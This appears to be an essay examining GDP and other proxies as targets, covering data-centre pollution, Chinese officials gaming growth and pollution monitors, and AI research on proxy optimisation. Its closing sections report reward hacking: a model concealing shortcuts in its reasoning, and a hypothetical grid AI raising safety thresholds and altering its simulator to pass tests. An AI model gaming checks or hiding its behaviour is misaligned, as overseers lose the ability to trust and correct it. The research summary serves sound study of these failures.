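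The turbines at Colossus 2, a SpaceXAI data centre, show how harm can persist when it costs little to cause. They are in Southaven, Mississippi, near the Tennessee border. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports satellite measurements of nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant that irritates the lungs. Between April and July 2026, the excess near the turbines grew by about half the area's previous level, the most anomalous increase among 656 US urban locations. About 116,000 people live in the affected area, two-thirds of them in Tennessee.

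Qiang and colleagues estimate that the turbines cause about four early deaths a year, over 80% of them outside Mississippi. The estimated number of deaths doubles if they use a more recent study of how particles affect health. Nearly all the damage comes from turbines without a standard device that removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. Mississippi requires this device at the permanent power plant planned for the same site but not on the turbines, which it classes as mobile because each is expected to stay for less than a year. Over thirty years, fitting the device to new turbines would prevent damage worth about one and a half times its cost. The prevented damage would be worth less than the cost over a single stay, or over thirty years if Mississippi counted only the harm to its own residents.

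Michael Cork, who studies air pollution, reached a similar figure for a gas-powered data centre in Loudoun County, Virginia. He told the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health that the centre causes 3.4 to 6.5 early deaths a year. He co-founded a firm that carries out such analyses.

### Do data centres raise electricity bills?

Through 2024, data centres probably lowered electricity prices in most of the United States. Power lines cost about the same however much electricity they carry, and a large new customer helps pay for them. EPRI's *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) estimates that each doubling of data-centre capacity cut household prices by about 4%. EPRI is a research institute funded largely by power companies, but its researchers tried to account for data centres seeking out places with cheap electricity. They caution that supply shortages could reverse the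 effect.

The reversal seems to have reached PJM, the grid that serves all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM holds auctions to pay power stations to be available in a future year. Its independent monitor calculated that existing and forecast data centres had added $29.4 billion to the cost of the last four auctions, according to Utility Dive (2026). That comes to $10.48 per megawatt-hour in 2026, or roughly $110 a year for an average American household if suppliers pass it all on. Much of this money is for data centres not yet built. The monitor, Monitoring Analytics (2026), also reports that the total cost of wholesale power rose by 50% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, though data centres account for only part of the rise.

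Higher bills harm people differently from pollution, because most of the $29.4 billion goes to the owners of power stations, who gain roughly what bill payers lose. Real GDP doesn't show this transfer, just as it didn't show the poverty of the king's subjects in Lemieux's example.

### What local votes can tell us

On 3 November 2026, American voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local contests, with Harwood, North Dakota, the only exception (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They approved five complete bans and 12 partial ones, and rejected 13 measures that would have helped or endorsed data centres. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes the results to anger over utility costs and pollution.

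These votes are good evidence that many people who live near data centres, or might soon, expect to lose more than they gain from them. GDP doesn't measure those expectations. But the 41 places weren't a random sample, since campaigners tend to organise votes where opposition is already strong. Residents also had good reason to weigh only the local effects. People everywhere use the AI, but only the town hears the noise, so it can sensibly refuse a data centre that would benefit the country as a whole.

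Voters may also be mistaken about the harms. Masley's *A history of the data center panic* describes an influential early estimate of AI's carbon emissions that was about 90 times too high. And some of the people harmed can't vote where the harm is caused, such as the Memphis residents who breathe exhaust from Southaven, Mississippi.

### When the buyers themselves lose

People choose to use TikTok, unlike a factory's neighbours, who don't choose to breathe its smoke. Economists usually infer from this choice that TikTok makes its users better off. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) tested that inference on American college students, with real money at stake.

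The working version of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* reports how much students would want to be paid to deactivate their TikTok or Instagram accounts for four weeks while other students kept theirs. It also reports how much they would pay, or want to be paid, to have everyone's accounts deactivated, including their own. On average, TikTok users wanted $59 to leave by themselves but would pay $28 for everyone to leave together. For Instagram, the two figures were $47 and $10.

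If we set the value of a world without TikTok at zero, an average user's choices look like this:

| Situation | Value to her |
|---|---|
| Nobody uses TikTok | $0 |
| Everybody uses it, including her | −$28 |
| Everybody uses it except her | −$87 |

She can't choose the first row by herself. Because everyone else is on TikTok, she is $59 better off joining them, and so is everyone like her. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) calls this a product market trap.

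With the same numbers, use can grow while users become worse off. Suppose that being on TikTok always leaves her $28 worse off, and that staying off leaves her worse off by $87 times the share of her friends who are on it. She will join once about a third of them have, because 87 × share is then greater than 28. A few students who really enjoy TikTok could bring it to that level, and everyone else would then join to avoid being left out. Such enthusiasts do exist, since many users still gain from these apps. The researchers estimated that TikTok leaves 64% of its active users worse off, and Instagram 48%.

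This is a serious problem for attempts to add free goods to GDP. The method that Brynjolfsson and colleagues used for Facebook would count TikTok as a benefit of $59 per student, even though the average student would rather it didn't exist.

These results may not apply to other age groups, since college students may feel more pressure to keep up with their friends than older people do. Most products also don't work this way. A refrigerator is just as useful if the neighbours don't have one, and people who need insulin need it whether or not their friends use it. But Verdon may be wrong to treat TikTok as an example of people maximising pleasure, since many of these students seemed to use it to avoid being left out.

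### Do richer societies clean up?

Andreessen sees no inherent conflict between the techno-capital machine and nature. *“The Techno-Optimist Manifesto” (Marc Andreessen in the energy debate)* (Bradley, 2023) reprints his argument that advanced societies improve their environment and stagnant ones ruin it. Andreessen points out that Americans emit less carbon per person than they did a century ago. He adds that nuclear fission could give everyone virtually unlimited energy without emissions, but that "bad ideas" have stopped people from building the plants.

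Growth can reduce the harm from pollution. Smoke from cooking over wood, dung and coal kills around three million people a year, nearly all of them in poorer countries. Families stop breathing it when they can afford gas or electricity. Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger found in 1995 that most of the pollutants they studied got worse in the early stages of growth and then improved, usually before income reached $8,000 per person in 1985 dollars.

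Carbon emissions can also fall while an economy grows, which economists call absolute decoupling. America's fell by about a fifth between 2005 and 2023 while real GDP grew by about 40%, and moving factories abroad explains only a small part of the fall. But Andreessen's comparison with a century ago uses emissions per person, while the climate responds to total emissions, which are more than twice as high because the population has roughly tripled.

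Post-growth scholars accept that decoupling happens but think it is far too slow. Jefim Vogel and Jason Hickel found in 2023 that 11 rich countries had achieved it, but that at their recent pace they would take over 220 years on average to cut emissions by 95%. That projection may be too gloomy, because clean technology keeps getting cheaper. Their worry about speed is still reasonable, because

growth in emissions ≈ growth in GDP − yearly fall in emissions per dollar of GDP

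World GDP has recently grown by about 3% a year while emissions per dollar have fallen by 2–3%, so total emissions have kept rising slowly. If accelerationists achieved growth of 10% a year, emissions per dollar would have to fall by about 10% a year to keep the total steady, a rate no large economy has sustained for long.

The best evidence suggests that regulation is the main reason ordinary air pollution has fallen. Emissions of the main pollutants from American factories fell by about 60% between 1990 and 2008, even as output rose. Joseph Shapiro and Reed Walker compared possible causes, including higher productivity, foreign trade and stricter rules, and concluded that the rules accounted for most of the fall. Lucas Henneman and colleagues estimated that pollution from American coal plants killed about 43,000 people a year between 1999 and 2007, but only 1,600 in 2020. Much of that decline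 came from regulations that led power companies to fit filters or close plants. Cheap gas from fracking also helped, which Andreessen can fairly count as a success for technology and markets.

Growth may still help indirectly, since richer voters can better afford strict rules and tend to demand them. But this isn't automatic. The turbines in Southaven belong to one of the best-funded industries in the richest large country, and many of them still lack a device that would be worth its cost.

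Andreessen's case is strongest on nuclear power. Coal has killed several hundred times as many people per unit of electricity as nuclear power, even including the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. Stephen Jarvis and colleagues estimated that Germany's phase-out of its reactors, which was meant to protect people from the technology, caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly because coal plants ran more.

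Nuclear plants are slow to build. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia came online about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate. Even if lighter regulation halved the construction time, nuclear would be too slow for AI companies, which want power within months. Qiang and colleagues report that the gas-fired capacity under development to directly power American data centres nearly doubled in the first half of 2026, to 189 gigawatts. Nearly half of the proposed equipment is engines and simple turbines, which pollute more than the best gas plants. So going as fast as possible favours dirtier power, even if nuclear could eventually replace it.

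Andreessen's example of environmental ruin under communism also gives his argument little support. The Aral Sea, in Central Asia, largely dried up after Soviet planners diverted its rivers to irrigate cotton. This shows that abolishing markets doesn't protect nature. But the planners were trying to increase output, which included the cotton but not the harm from the salty dust that people breathed.

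## What happens when officials are rewarded for growth?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once someone makes it a target. It is named after Charles Goodhart, who advised the Bank of England in the early 1970s. British economists had found a steady relationship between interest rates, incomes and how much money people held, so the Bank hoped to control the money supply by moving interest rates. In 1971 it lifted its limits on bank lending. Banks began competing hard for deposits, and the money supply grew much faster than the old relationship predicted. Goodhart concluded in 1975 that any such pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

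People now apply Goodhart's law to exam marks, hospital waiting times and much else, often without explaining why the measure failed. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, each of which can affect growth.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Suppose a government promotes the governor whose province grew fastest. Some of that growth came from good decisions, and some from a jump in the price of the coal under the province. Manheim and Garrabrant write this as

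measure = goal + noise

and call the resulting failure *regressional*, because anyone who picks the highest scores also picks the luckiest ones. If skill and luck are independent and vary equally between provinces, a governor who beats the average by four points probably owes only two of them to skill. No inexact measure escapes this problem, but it is a mild one. Governors with higher scores are still better on average, only by less than their scores suggest.

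*Extremal* failure happens when someone pushes a measure beyond the range where its link with the goal was observed. Among countries that use little energy, those that use more tend to have longer life expectancy, but Andreessen's thousandfold increase in energy use would make the Earth uninhabitable. AI researchers have since worked out mathematically when pushing a proxy further makes the intended outcome worse and when the outcome merely stops improving.

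In *causal* failure, someone raises the measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal. Towns that build a lot of housing usually have families waiting to move in. A mayor might notice that such towns have high output, and borrow money to build apartment blocks where nobody wants to live. Construction counts as investment even if the apartments stay empty, so local GDP rises during the building work and every figure the mayor reports is accurate.

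*Adversarial* failure requires a second person with his own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people responded by breeding cobras. The equivalent for growth is an official who wants a promotion and has some control over the statistics office.

### Careers that depended on growth

China is the best place to look for these failures, because the Communist Party appoints local leaders from above and for decades told them to put growth first. In *Political turnover and economic performance*, Li and Zhou (2005) followed the careers of top provincial leaders between 1979 and 1995. Leaders whose provinces performed better economically were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their jobs.

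Later studies have found a less consistent link between growth and promotion. Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim, in *Complementary Roles of Connections and Performance in Political Selection in China*, also found that growth and promotion went together between 1993 and 2009, but more strongly for leaders who had once worked alongside top politicians. Michael Wiebe studied leaders one level down, in prefectures, and found no link, as he reports in his thesis, *Essays in Chinese political economy*, and in a post, *Replicating the literature on meritocratic promotion in China* (2021).

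Even if Wiebe is right about who got promoted, officials may have pursued growth because they believed it would improve their chances. *Bureaucrat promotion, land expropriation and economic performance* (2021) tests this using the number of rivals each prefecture's party secretary faced. With a fixed number of promotions, extra effort can improve a secretary's chances a lot when there are few rivals, but barely at all when there are many. The number of rivals was unrelated to the observable characteristics of the secretary or the prefecture, so comparing secretaries with few and many rivals is somewhat like running an experiment.

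Secretaries with fewer rivals produced faster GDP growth. Satellites also recorded more light at night in their prefectures, which suggests that the growth was at least partly real. But these secretaries also took more farmland from the people who worked it, much of it illegally. The same incentive therefore produced both real output and serious harm, but GDP growth measured only the output.

### Provinces that added up to more than China

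In 2007 Li Keqiang, then party leader of Liaoning province and later China's premier, told the American ambassador that local GDP figures were "man-made". He said he preferred to look at electricity use, rail cargo and bank loans.

According to *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019), local governments pay the staff of local statistical bureaus and decide on their promotions, which creates pressure to exaggerate the figures. The National Bureau of Statistics knows this, so it combines the local data with its own sources to produce the national figure. Anyone can then compare the sum of the provincial figures with the national one.

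In the mid-1990s the provinces together reported 4–6% less output than the national bureau did. After 2003 they reported more, and from the mid-2000s the excess was about 5% of GDP, all of it from industry. On the spending side, provinces overstated investment, and the excess reached about 13% of GDP in 2016. Local accounts then failed to balance, because provinces claimed to have consumed and invested more than they had produced. Statisticians recorded the difference as negative net exports.

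The national bureau's corrections seem to have worked until about 2008. Chen and colleagues checked them against value-added tax receipts, which are harder to fake because somebody has to hand over the money. They estimate that growth between 2010 and 2016 was about 1.8 percentage points a year lower than the official rate, which averaged a little under 8%. At the lower rate, the economy in 2016 would have been about a tenth smaller than reported. A separate method, using indicators such as night-time lights, electricity and rail cargo, also suggested that the corrections had become too small.

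The provinces' consumption figures look more reliable. They add up to almost exactly the national figure, which is reassuring for anyone who cares about living standards. The match doesn't prove they are accurate, though, because the national bureau made no correction to consumption and relies partly on the same household surveys.

Other governments also seem to exaggerate their growth. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compared reported GDP growth with growth in night-time lights in 184 countries between 1992 and 2013. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%, so they would report true growth of 2% as 2.7%.

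Martinez accounts for many differences between countries and finds a larger gap where governments have more reason to exaggerate or fewer constraints on doing so. He also told the Harris School of Public Policy that the inflated figures are mostly in public investment and government consumption. Trade figures look accurate, perhaps because trading partners keep their own records. This pattern resembles the one in China, where local officials exaggerated investment. Autocracies might differ from democracies in how much light they emit per dollar of output, but differences in street lighting can't easily explain the pattern.

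Electricity use and night-time lights are useful checks on reported growth because few officials win promotion for raising them. If China had promoted mayors for electricity use, some would have wasted it to raise the figure, for example by lighting empty buildings. Energy, Verdon's preferred measure, would therefore become less reliable if anyone adopted his proposal to maximise it.

### Cleaning the river above the monitor

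Officials can also report growth accurately while neglecting everything else. In the 1990s China's central government treated GDP growth as the national priority and set local officials no strict targets for water pollution. By 2000 the water in about 70% of the country's rivers was unsafe to drink. The government had monitoring stations along the rivers, but mainly for scientific purposes.

In 2003, the Chinese government began to use the stations' readings in deciding which officials to promote. *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2020) uses this change as a natural test of officials' motives. A station detects pollution from factories upstream but not from those just downstream, because the river carries their pollution away from it. If officials wanted clean readings rather than clean water, they would concentrate on the factories upstream instead of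 treating both groups alike.

The officials concentrated enforcement on factories upstream of water monitors. Polluting factories just upstream of a monitor emitted over 57% less than those just downstream, measured by chemical oxygen demand (the oxygen needed to break down the waste in the water). The upstream factories were also more than 24% less productive, because they had to spend money on equipment that cleaned their waste without increasing their output.

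Several details make explanations other than promotion incentives unlikely. The productivity gap appeared only after 2003 and only in polluting industries, and it came mainly from cities whose leaders could still be promoted. Officials left factories alone if they were more than a few kilometres upstream, where the pollution would disperse before it reached the monitor. Upstream factories paid higher pollution fees than downstream ones, even though the downstream ones emitted more. The gap was especially large around automated stations, which suggests that some officials found it easier to alter the readings at manual ones.

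The water target probably saved many lives, even though officials gamed it. Average water quality at the monitoring stations improved by more than 0.6 of a grade on a six-grade scale between 2002 and 2007, and industrial emissions fell across the whole country. Guojun He and colleagues calculate, from earlier research on digestive cancer, that an improvement of that size would reduce the national rate of the disease by 5.8%. They put the economic cost at over 800 billion yuan between 2000 and 2007.

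### Did the growth target work?

Chinese people became much better off over these decades. By the World Bank's count, the number living on less than $1.90 a day fell by nearly 800 million in the forty years after 1978. An international team of health researchers found that 19-year-old Chinese men were about 8 centimetres taller in 2019 than in 1985, among the largest gains in the world. Good childhood nutrition makes people taller, and mayors had little to gain from inflating height figures.

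False figures are a small part of what happened when China rewarded officials for growth. Official growth averaged about 10% a year between 1992 and 2013, enough to multiply output by 7.4. Martinez doesn't claim that China exaggerated as much as the average autocracy in his study, but if it did, true growth would have been 7.4% a year and output would still have risen about 4.5-fold.

Neglect did more damage. People drank from those rivers, and farmers lost their land. Life satisfaction in China also fell during part of the boom, and much of the country's gain in life expectancy came before the boom began. But a family that had gone hungry in 1978 would hardly have wanted the country to stay poor to avoid these harms.

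The timing best fits the view that growth was a good proxy for welfare at first and a worse one later. When a county has dirt roads and no factories, the easiest way to raise its output is often to build things that people need. Once those are built, it is harder to raise output in useful ways, and an ambitious official has more reason to build things nobody needs or to make up output figures. Provinces began to overstate output after 2003, and the national statistics bureau's corrections stopped keeping up after 2008. In 2018 Binhai, a district of Tianjin, cut its reported output for 2016 by about a third. In 2019 the bureau took over calculating provincial GDP.

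The global financial crisis could also explain some of this timing, since it made growth targets harder to hit just when the corrections began to fail. It is unclear how much of China's boom the promotion system caused. China let families farm their own plots, opened to foreign trade and allowed millions to move to cities, and these reforms would have raised output however officials were promoted. If Wiebe's result holds more widely, China is weaker evidence than it first appears that rewarding growth works.

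### Does anyone in a market economy maximise GDP?

A defender of growth can reply that China's problems came from giving officials targets, which accelerationists oppose. In a market economy, firms pursue profit and families pursue their own plans, and GDP is a by-product that nobody tries to maximise. It is also hard to manipulate in a country with independent statisticians, who compile it from thousands of tax records, surveys and customs forms. Since broader measures such as Jones and Klenow's correlate closely with GDP, replacing it might rarely change a government's decisions.

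Local statistical bureaus in China exaggerated growth because their staff answered to the officials whose performance they were measuring. Most rich democracies have removed that conflict of interest, but not every temptation to exaggerate. In 2006 Greece announced that its GDP was about 25% larger than it had thought, partly because it was now counting more of the black market. The revision also made its budget deficit look smaller as a share of GDP, which the European Union limits to 3%. The EU's statistical office accepted an increase of 9.6%.

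However, if GDP has been a good guide to welfare *because* nobody was maximising it, as the reply suggests, its record doesn't show how well it would work as a target. The same problem applies to energy capture, which Verdon wants civilisation to maximise.

Andreessen can avoid this by saying that he wants free markets, with growth as the result. But firms in free markets maximise profit, which is only a proxy for the good they do. Coal companies earned profits while their smoke killed people, and TikTok profits from students who would pay to have everyone leave it. Competition makes firms pursue profit harder than any governor pursues GDP. Goodhart's law would then apply to profit, and GDP would count the profits without showing which came at other people's expense.

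### New rules for the national accounts

Governments could also reward officials for something closer to welfare. In June 2025 the UN Economic and Social Council recommended a revised version of the System of National Accounts, the international rules for calculating GDP, as the world standard. Countries aim to adopt it by 2029–30.

The new rules put more emphasis on net domestic product, according to Harper (2025), in *The 2025 SNA and measuring well-being and sustainability*. Harper managed the revision. The measure is roughly

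net domestic product = GDP − wear and tear − natural resources used up

Suppose a country pumps more oil and its GDP rises by 10, but the extra pumping uses up reserves worth 8. Net domestic product, which subtracts that loss, rises by only 2. A governor judged by this measure would have less reason to drain an oilfield before the next round of promotions. Changemakr reported that governments had agreed to call net domestic product the "conceptually preferred measure of economic growth".

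Switching to net domestic product would help less with China's other problems. The mayor's empty apartment blocks would still count as investment when new, and statisticians would deduct their cost only gradually as they aged. The measure would still omit the harm from smoke that kills a retired neighbour. Under the new rules, countries are also asked to report income for each tenth of the population, which would reveal the king's income in Lemieux's example, and encouraged to keep separate accounts of unpaid housework.

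Revised accounts can't fully measure welfare, because they value goods at the prices people exchange them for. The OECD's *Measuring Natural Resources* points out that this is fundamentally different from valuing goods by how much they benefit people. The accounts therefore leave out consumer surplus. A draft chapter for the new rules, the UN Statistics Division's *National accounts and its contribution to measuring well-being and sustainability*, acknowledges the criticism that using GDP to judge well-being leads to poor policy, but doesn't propose a single replacement.

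### Thirty-one numbers or one?

The UN Secretary-General asked the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, whose members include the economist Joseph Stiglitz, for something broader than GDP. The group's *Counting What Counts*, published in May 2026, proposes keeping GDP and adding 31 indicators. The indicators include healthy life expectancy, loneliness, air pollution in cities, unpaid care work, the wealth of the richest 1% and whether people feel safe walking alone after dark. The group credits GDP growth with contributing indirectly to longer lives and lower infant mortality.

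With 31 indicators, a country can improve on some and get worse on others, and the list can't settle whether it is better off overall. The experts considered single "headline" numbers but couldn't agree on one. One option was to take household income and lower it for countries more unequal than a fixed reference level. If we measure inequality by the Gini index G, which runs from 0 to 1, a simple version would be

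adjusted income = average income × (1 − G) / (1 − reference G)

Suppose the king takes all the growth, so that average income rises by 10% while everyone else's income stays the same. If G was 0.36, it rises to about 0.42, and adjusted income doesn't change. If his subjects also get poorer, as they do in Lemieux's example, adjusted income falls. The other option would also penalise countries for poor health or a poor environment, but economists would first have to find out how much income people would give up for benefits such as cleaner air. Equal weights would avoid that research, but there is no good reason to think people value everything equally.

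Governments also disagree about how many headline numbers to use, if any. A September paper summarising contributions to the talks recorded that some favoured none, others a few and others a single index (United Nations, 2026). The talks resumed in November and should lead to negotiations on a General Assembly resolution. The United Nations University argues that a headline number is critically important, because scattered indicators tend to become secondary priorities and fail to steer decisions. GDP is also available sooner. Many countries publish it every quarter, while several of the 31 indicators arrive two to four years late.

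But when a number affects decisions, officials also have a reason to manipulate it. Air pollution in cities is one of the 31 measures, and in 2016 officials in the Chinese city of Xi'an stuffed cotton into air-quality monitors to improve the readings. Narrow targets can mislead honest officials too. *The Consequences of Spatially Differentiated Water Pollution Regulation in China* (Chen, Kahn and colleagues) found that rules for the Yangtze focused on chemical oxygen demand, which left officials little reason to tackle more harmful pollutants.

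Better measurement can help a good deal. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) found that when China installed automatic water monitors, counties upstream cut their wastewater emissions by 22%, and deaths from digestive diseases fell by 2.26 per 10,000 people. But VoxChina's *Pollution in the Rain* describes reports of firms that get around the monitors by waiting for rain before releasing their waste.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom suggested a different remedy in 1991. An official might divide her week between attracting factories, which her superiors can measure, and protecting farmers from illegal land seizures, which they can't. If they increase the reward for factories, she will attract more of them but spend less time protecting farmers. Unless her superiors can find a way to measure the neglected work, they may do better to offer a smaller reward for the work they can measure.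 So even someone who thinks growth is the best single proxy for welfare could want to reward officials less for it.

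## Does the theory of proxy optimisation in AI apply to economies?

AI developers can't write down everything people want from an AI system, so they train it to score well on a simpler proxy. A government that wants to raise welfare faces the same difficulty. Researchers have proved theorems about what happens when a system optimises a proxy very hard, and have observed the effects in experiments. Many of the theorems concern only goals, proxies and limited resources, so they might also apply to economies.

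### What happens to whatever the proxy omits

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagine a robot that changes the world on behalf of someone who cares about several of the world's features. She wants more of each, but past some point more of one leaves fewer resources for the others. She gives the robot a proxy that counts only some of these features.

They prove that if the robot settles where the proxy is highest, every feature the proxy omits will be at its lowest possible value. Suppose one omitted feature, say clean air, were still above its minimum. The robot could let the air get slightly dirtier, use the resources this frees for something the proxy includes, and raise its score. So it can't have reached the highest score yet.

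Their example is a website that recommends videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the videos and the well-being of the community, but their proxy counts only the first two. The true value is the sum of the site's scores on all four features. Because users have limited attention, the squares of those scores can't add up to more than 100. The best site scores 5 on each feature, for a total of 20. A site that maximises the proxy scores about 7.1 on each of the two features it counts. If zero is the lowest possible score, the site scores 0 on the other two, for a total of about 14.1.

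Losing the omitted features isn't always a disaster, because the gain in the others may be worth more. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition under which the person's losses become as large as you like, provided that some omitted feature can fall far enough. The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), objects that it may not be able to fall that far. The condition also excludes any goal with a limit to how bad things can get, although a proxy can plainly fail in those cases too. Neth proposes two simpler conditions:

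- **Minimal Balance:** in the best achievable state, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum.
- **Actual Balance:** some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every achievable state that reduces it to the minimum is worse than today.

If Minimal Balance holds, maximising the proxy can't lead to the best state. If Actual Balance holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing would. Neth counts GDP among the proxies that can fail in this way.

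### Why the starting point matters

Neth illustrates this with two features, x and y, which matter equally, so the true value is x + y. The proxy measures only x. Neither feature can fall below zero, and 2^x + 2^y can't exceed 20, so each further unit of either feature uses up twice as much of the 20 as the one before. Someone who maximises x ends with y at zero, where 2^y is 1. That leaves 19 for 2^x, so x reaches about 4.25.

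| Starting point | Total at the start | Total when spare resources run out | Total at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 3, y = 3 | 6 | 6.58 | 4.25 |
| x = 2, y = 2 | 4 | 6 | 4.25 |

The third column applies if the optimiser uses up spare resources before taking any from y. Starting from (2, 2), x can rise to 4 without reducing y. Raising x by the last quarter of a unit then reduces y from 2 to 0.

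If x is economic output and y is everything valuable that output figures miss, a poor society that starts at (2, 2) gains from maximising growth, although it would gain far more by stopping early. One that starts at (3, 3) loses overall, because it has more of y to give up. This fits China's experience, where growth seems to have been a better target when counties had dirt roads than it was later. But a high income alone doesn't put a country in the second group, because a rich country that had already given up nearly all its y would have little left to lose.

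The example also puts a value on better measurement. The highest possible total is 6.64, reached when x and y are equal, and maximising x alone gives a total about 2.4 lower. Neth points out that finding out what people value and aiming at that is worthwhile if doing so reduces the total by less than 2.4.

Growth economists would object that the limit is fixed at 20, whereas better technology lets people have more of everything. If technology raised the limit to 65, maximising x would give 6 units of x and none of y, the same total as the society had when it started at (3, 3). Any higher limit would leave it better off than at the start. But the best possible total under a limit of 65 is about 10, so the society would still be missing a great deal.

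This reply works only if more x can make up for losing all of y. If the true value were x *times* y, a society with no y would have a true value of zero, however far technology raised the limit. Nothing can make up for losing breathable air, but most of what growth threatens is probably not essential in this way.

### Experiments with AI models

Companies train chatbots partly with a reward model, a second AI model trained on comparisons of answers to predict which ones people prefer. The reward model is a proxy for people's judgement. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) tests what happens when answers are heavily optimised to score well on this proxy. The test needed so many judgements that buying them from people would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller ones on its choices.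 They then optimised answers against the small models and checked the results with the large one.

The true score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. When they generated n answers and kept the one the proxy liked best, the true score followed

true score = d × (α − βd)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the model would ordinarily produce, and α and β are constants. The score peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues found this formula using up to 1,000 answers per question, and it went on to predict the results for 60,000. Training the proxy on more comparisons raised the true score and reduced overoptimisation.

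More recent experiments have found the same pattern in other kinds of training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a model trained to answer medical questions, with its answers scored against a checklist of what good answers contain. Its score on an independent test peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while its checklist score kept rising, to 72%. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The penalty made the model mention its shortcuts less often, but the model did not take fewer of them.

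A proxy can also fail without doing any damage. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal model learned to pack its answers with citations and legal jargon. Its proxy score climbed from −0.5 to 1.7, but its true score stayed near zero. Some flawed proxies still work well. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount, which still puts the answers in the right order. Likewise, a country that always overstated its output by 5% could still tell which policies raised it most.

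Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show what limits the benefit of pushing a proxy. In their model, the gain is at most roughly

σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(pM))

where σ is how much answers vary in quality, K is how far the optimiser may move from its starting point (d² in the earlier formula), M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy, and p is the share of possible answers that suit a given question. Once K exceeds log(pM), pushing harder brings no further benefit and may do harm. More data helps, but very slowly. Leaving p aside, doubling the gain from a thousand comparisons would take a trillion. The formula closely matched experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons.

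If something similar holds for economies, the benefit of pursuing growth depends on how much information about people's wishes reaches those who direct that growth. Prices carry a huge amount of this information, but only about things people can buy. Everything else is left to elections, which happen every few years and let each voter express very little.

### When the error has a heavy tail

Choosing the province with the fastest growth partly rewards luck, as Manheim and Garrabrant's first mechanism describes. This is a mild problem if luck follows a bell curve, but a serious one if luck is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme luck is rare but not rare enough to ignore. Wealth is heavy-tailed, unlike height, because some people are a thousand times richer than average but nobody is twice as tall.

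Suppose a ministry picks the project with the highest forecast benefit out of 1,000. If every forecast is within 10% of the truth, it will pick a very good project. If one of the forecasts is a hundred times too high, it will probably pick that project, which may be no better than one drawn at random.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation of the proxy is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. If the proxy's errors follow a bell curve, even the weak form sets in extremely slowly. If the errors have a heavier tail than the goal, the strong form can appear. The options with the very highest scores are then worse than those just below them, because a fairly high score usually takes both merit and a favourable error, while an extremely high one can come from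 error alone.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that in this case extreme selection does no better than choosing at random. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the goal, the gain can grow without limit. The reward models they tested looked mostly light-tailed, which is reassuring for chatbots, but they doubt that the errors are independent in practice. Independence matters because *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a case in which the error depends on the goal and a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster.

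For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough rule for how selective to be. If the proxy and the goal have correlation ρ, it may be counterproductive to select a smaller share of the options than

√(1/ρ² − 1)

Under this rule, a correlation of 0.9 justifies narrowing the choice no further than the top half, and a correlation of 0.99 no further than the top 14%. Narrowing it safely to the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. Jones and Klenow's correlation of 0.98 between GDP per person and their welfare measure would justify going no further than the top fifth.

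Nobody knows whether the gap between growth and welfare is heavy-tailed, and a correlation across 13 existing countries may not hold for untried policies. But some of the harms that growth figures largely miss are heavy-tailed. For example, a few wars and epidemics account for most of the deaths from such events. A plan with very high forecast growth could therefore rank well because the forecast left out a danger.

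### Why a crude proxy can work for a weak optimiser

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that the danger comes from competence. In one of their examples, an AI system runs the software for a power grid and is scored on having few outages and passing safety simulations. Most outages happen because equipment shuts itself down when a sensor reading is too high, so the system raises the shutdown thresholds. Then it alters the simulator so that the software still passes. A less capable system could not do this, and the grid would be safer as a result.

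Under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable optimiser of a fixed proxy will provably cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an impractically large amount of information about the goal. The main proof assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. The only relaxation of this assumption allows for known groups of equally good outcomes. People generalise much better than that, so the result may be too pessimistic.

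They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Even if people can convey very little about what they want, there is some proxy and some limited degree of optimisation that improves on the starting point. The optimiser in this result maximises

λ × proxy score − distance from its original behaviour

where a small λ keeps it close to what it did before. The proof shows that a suitable proxy and λ exist, but it doesn't say how to find them.

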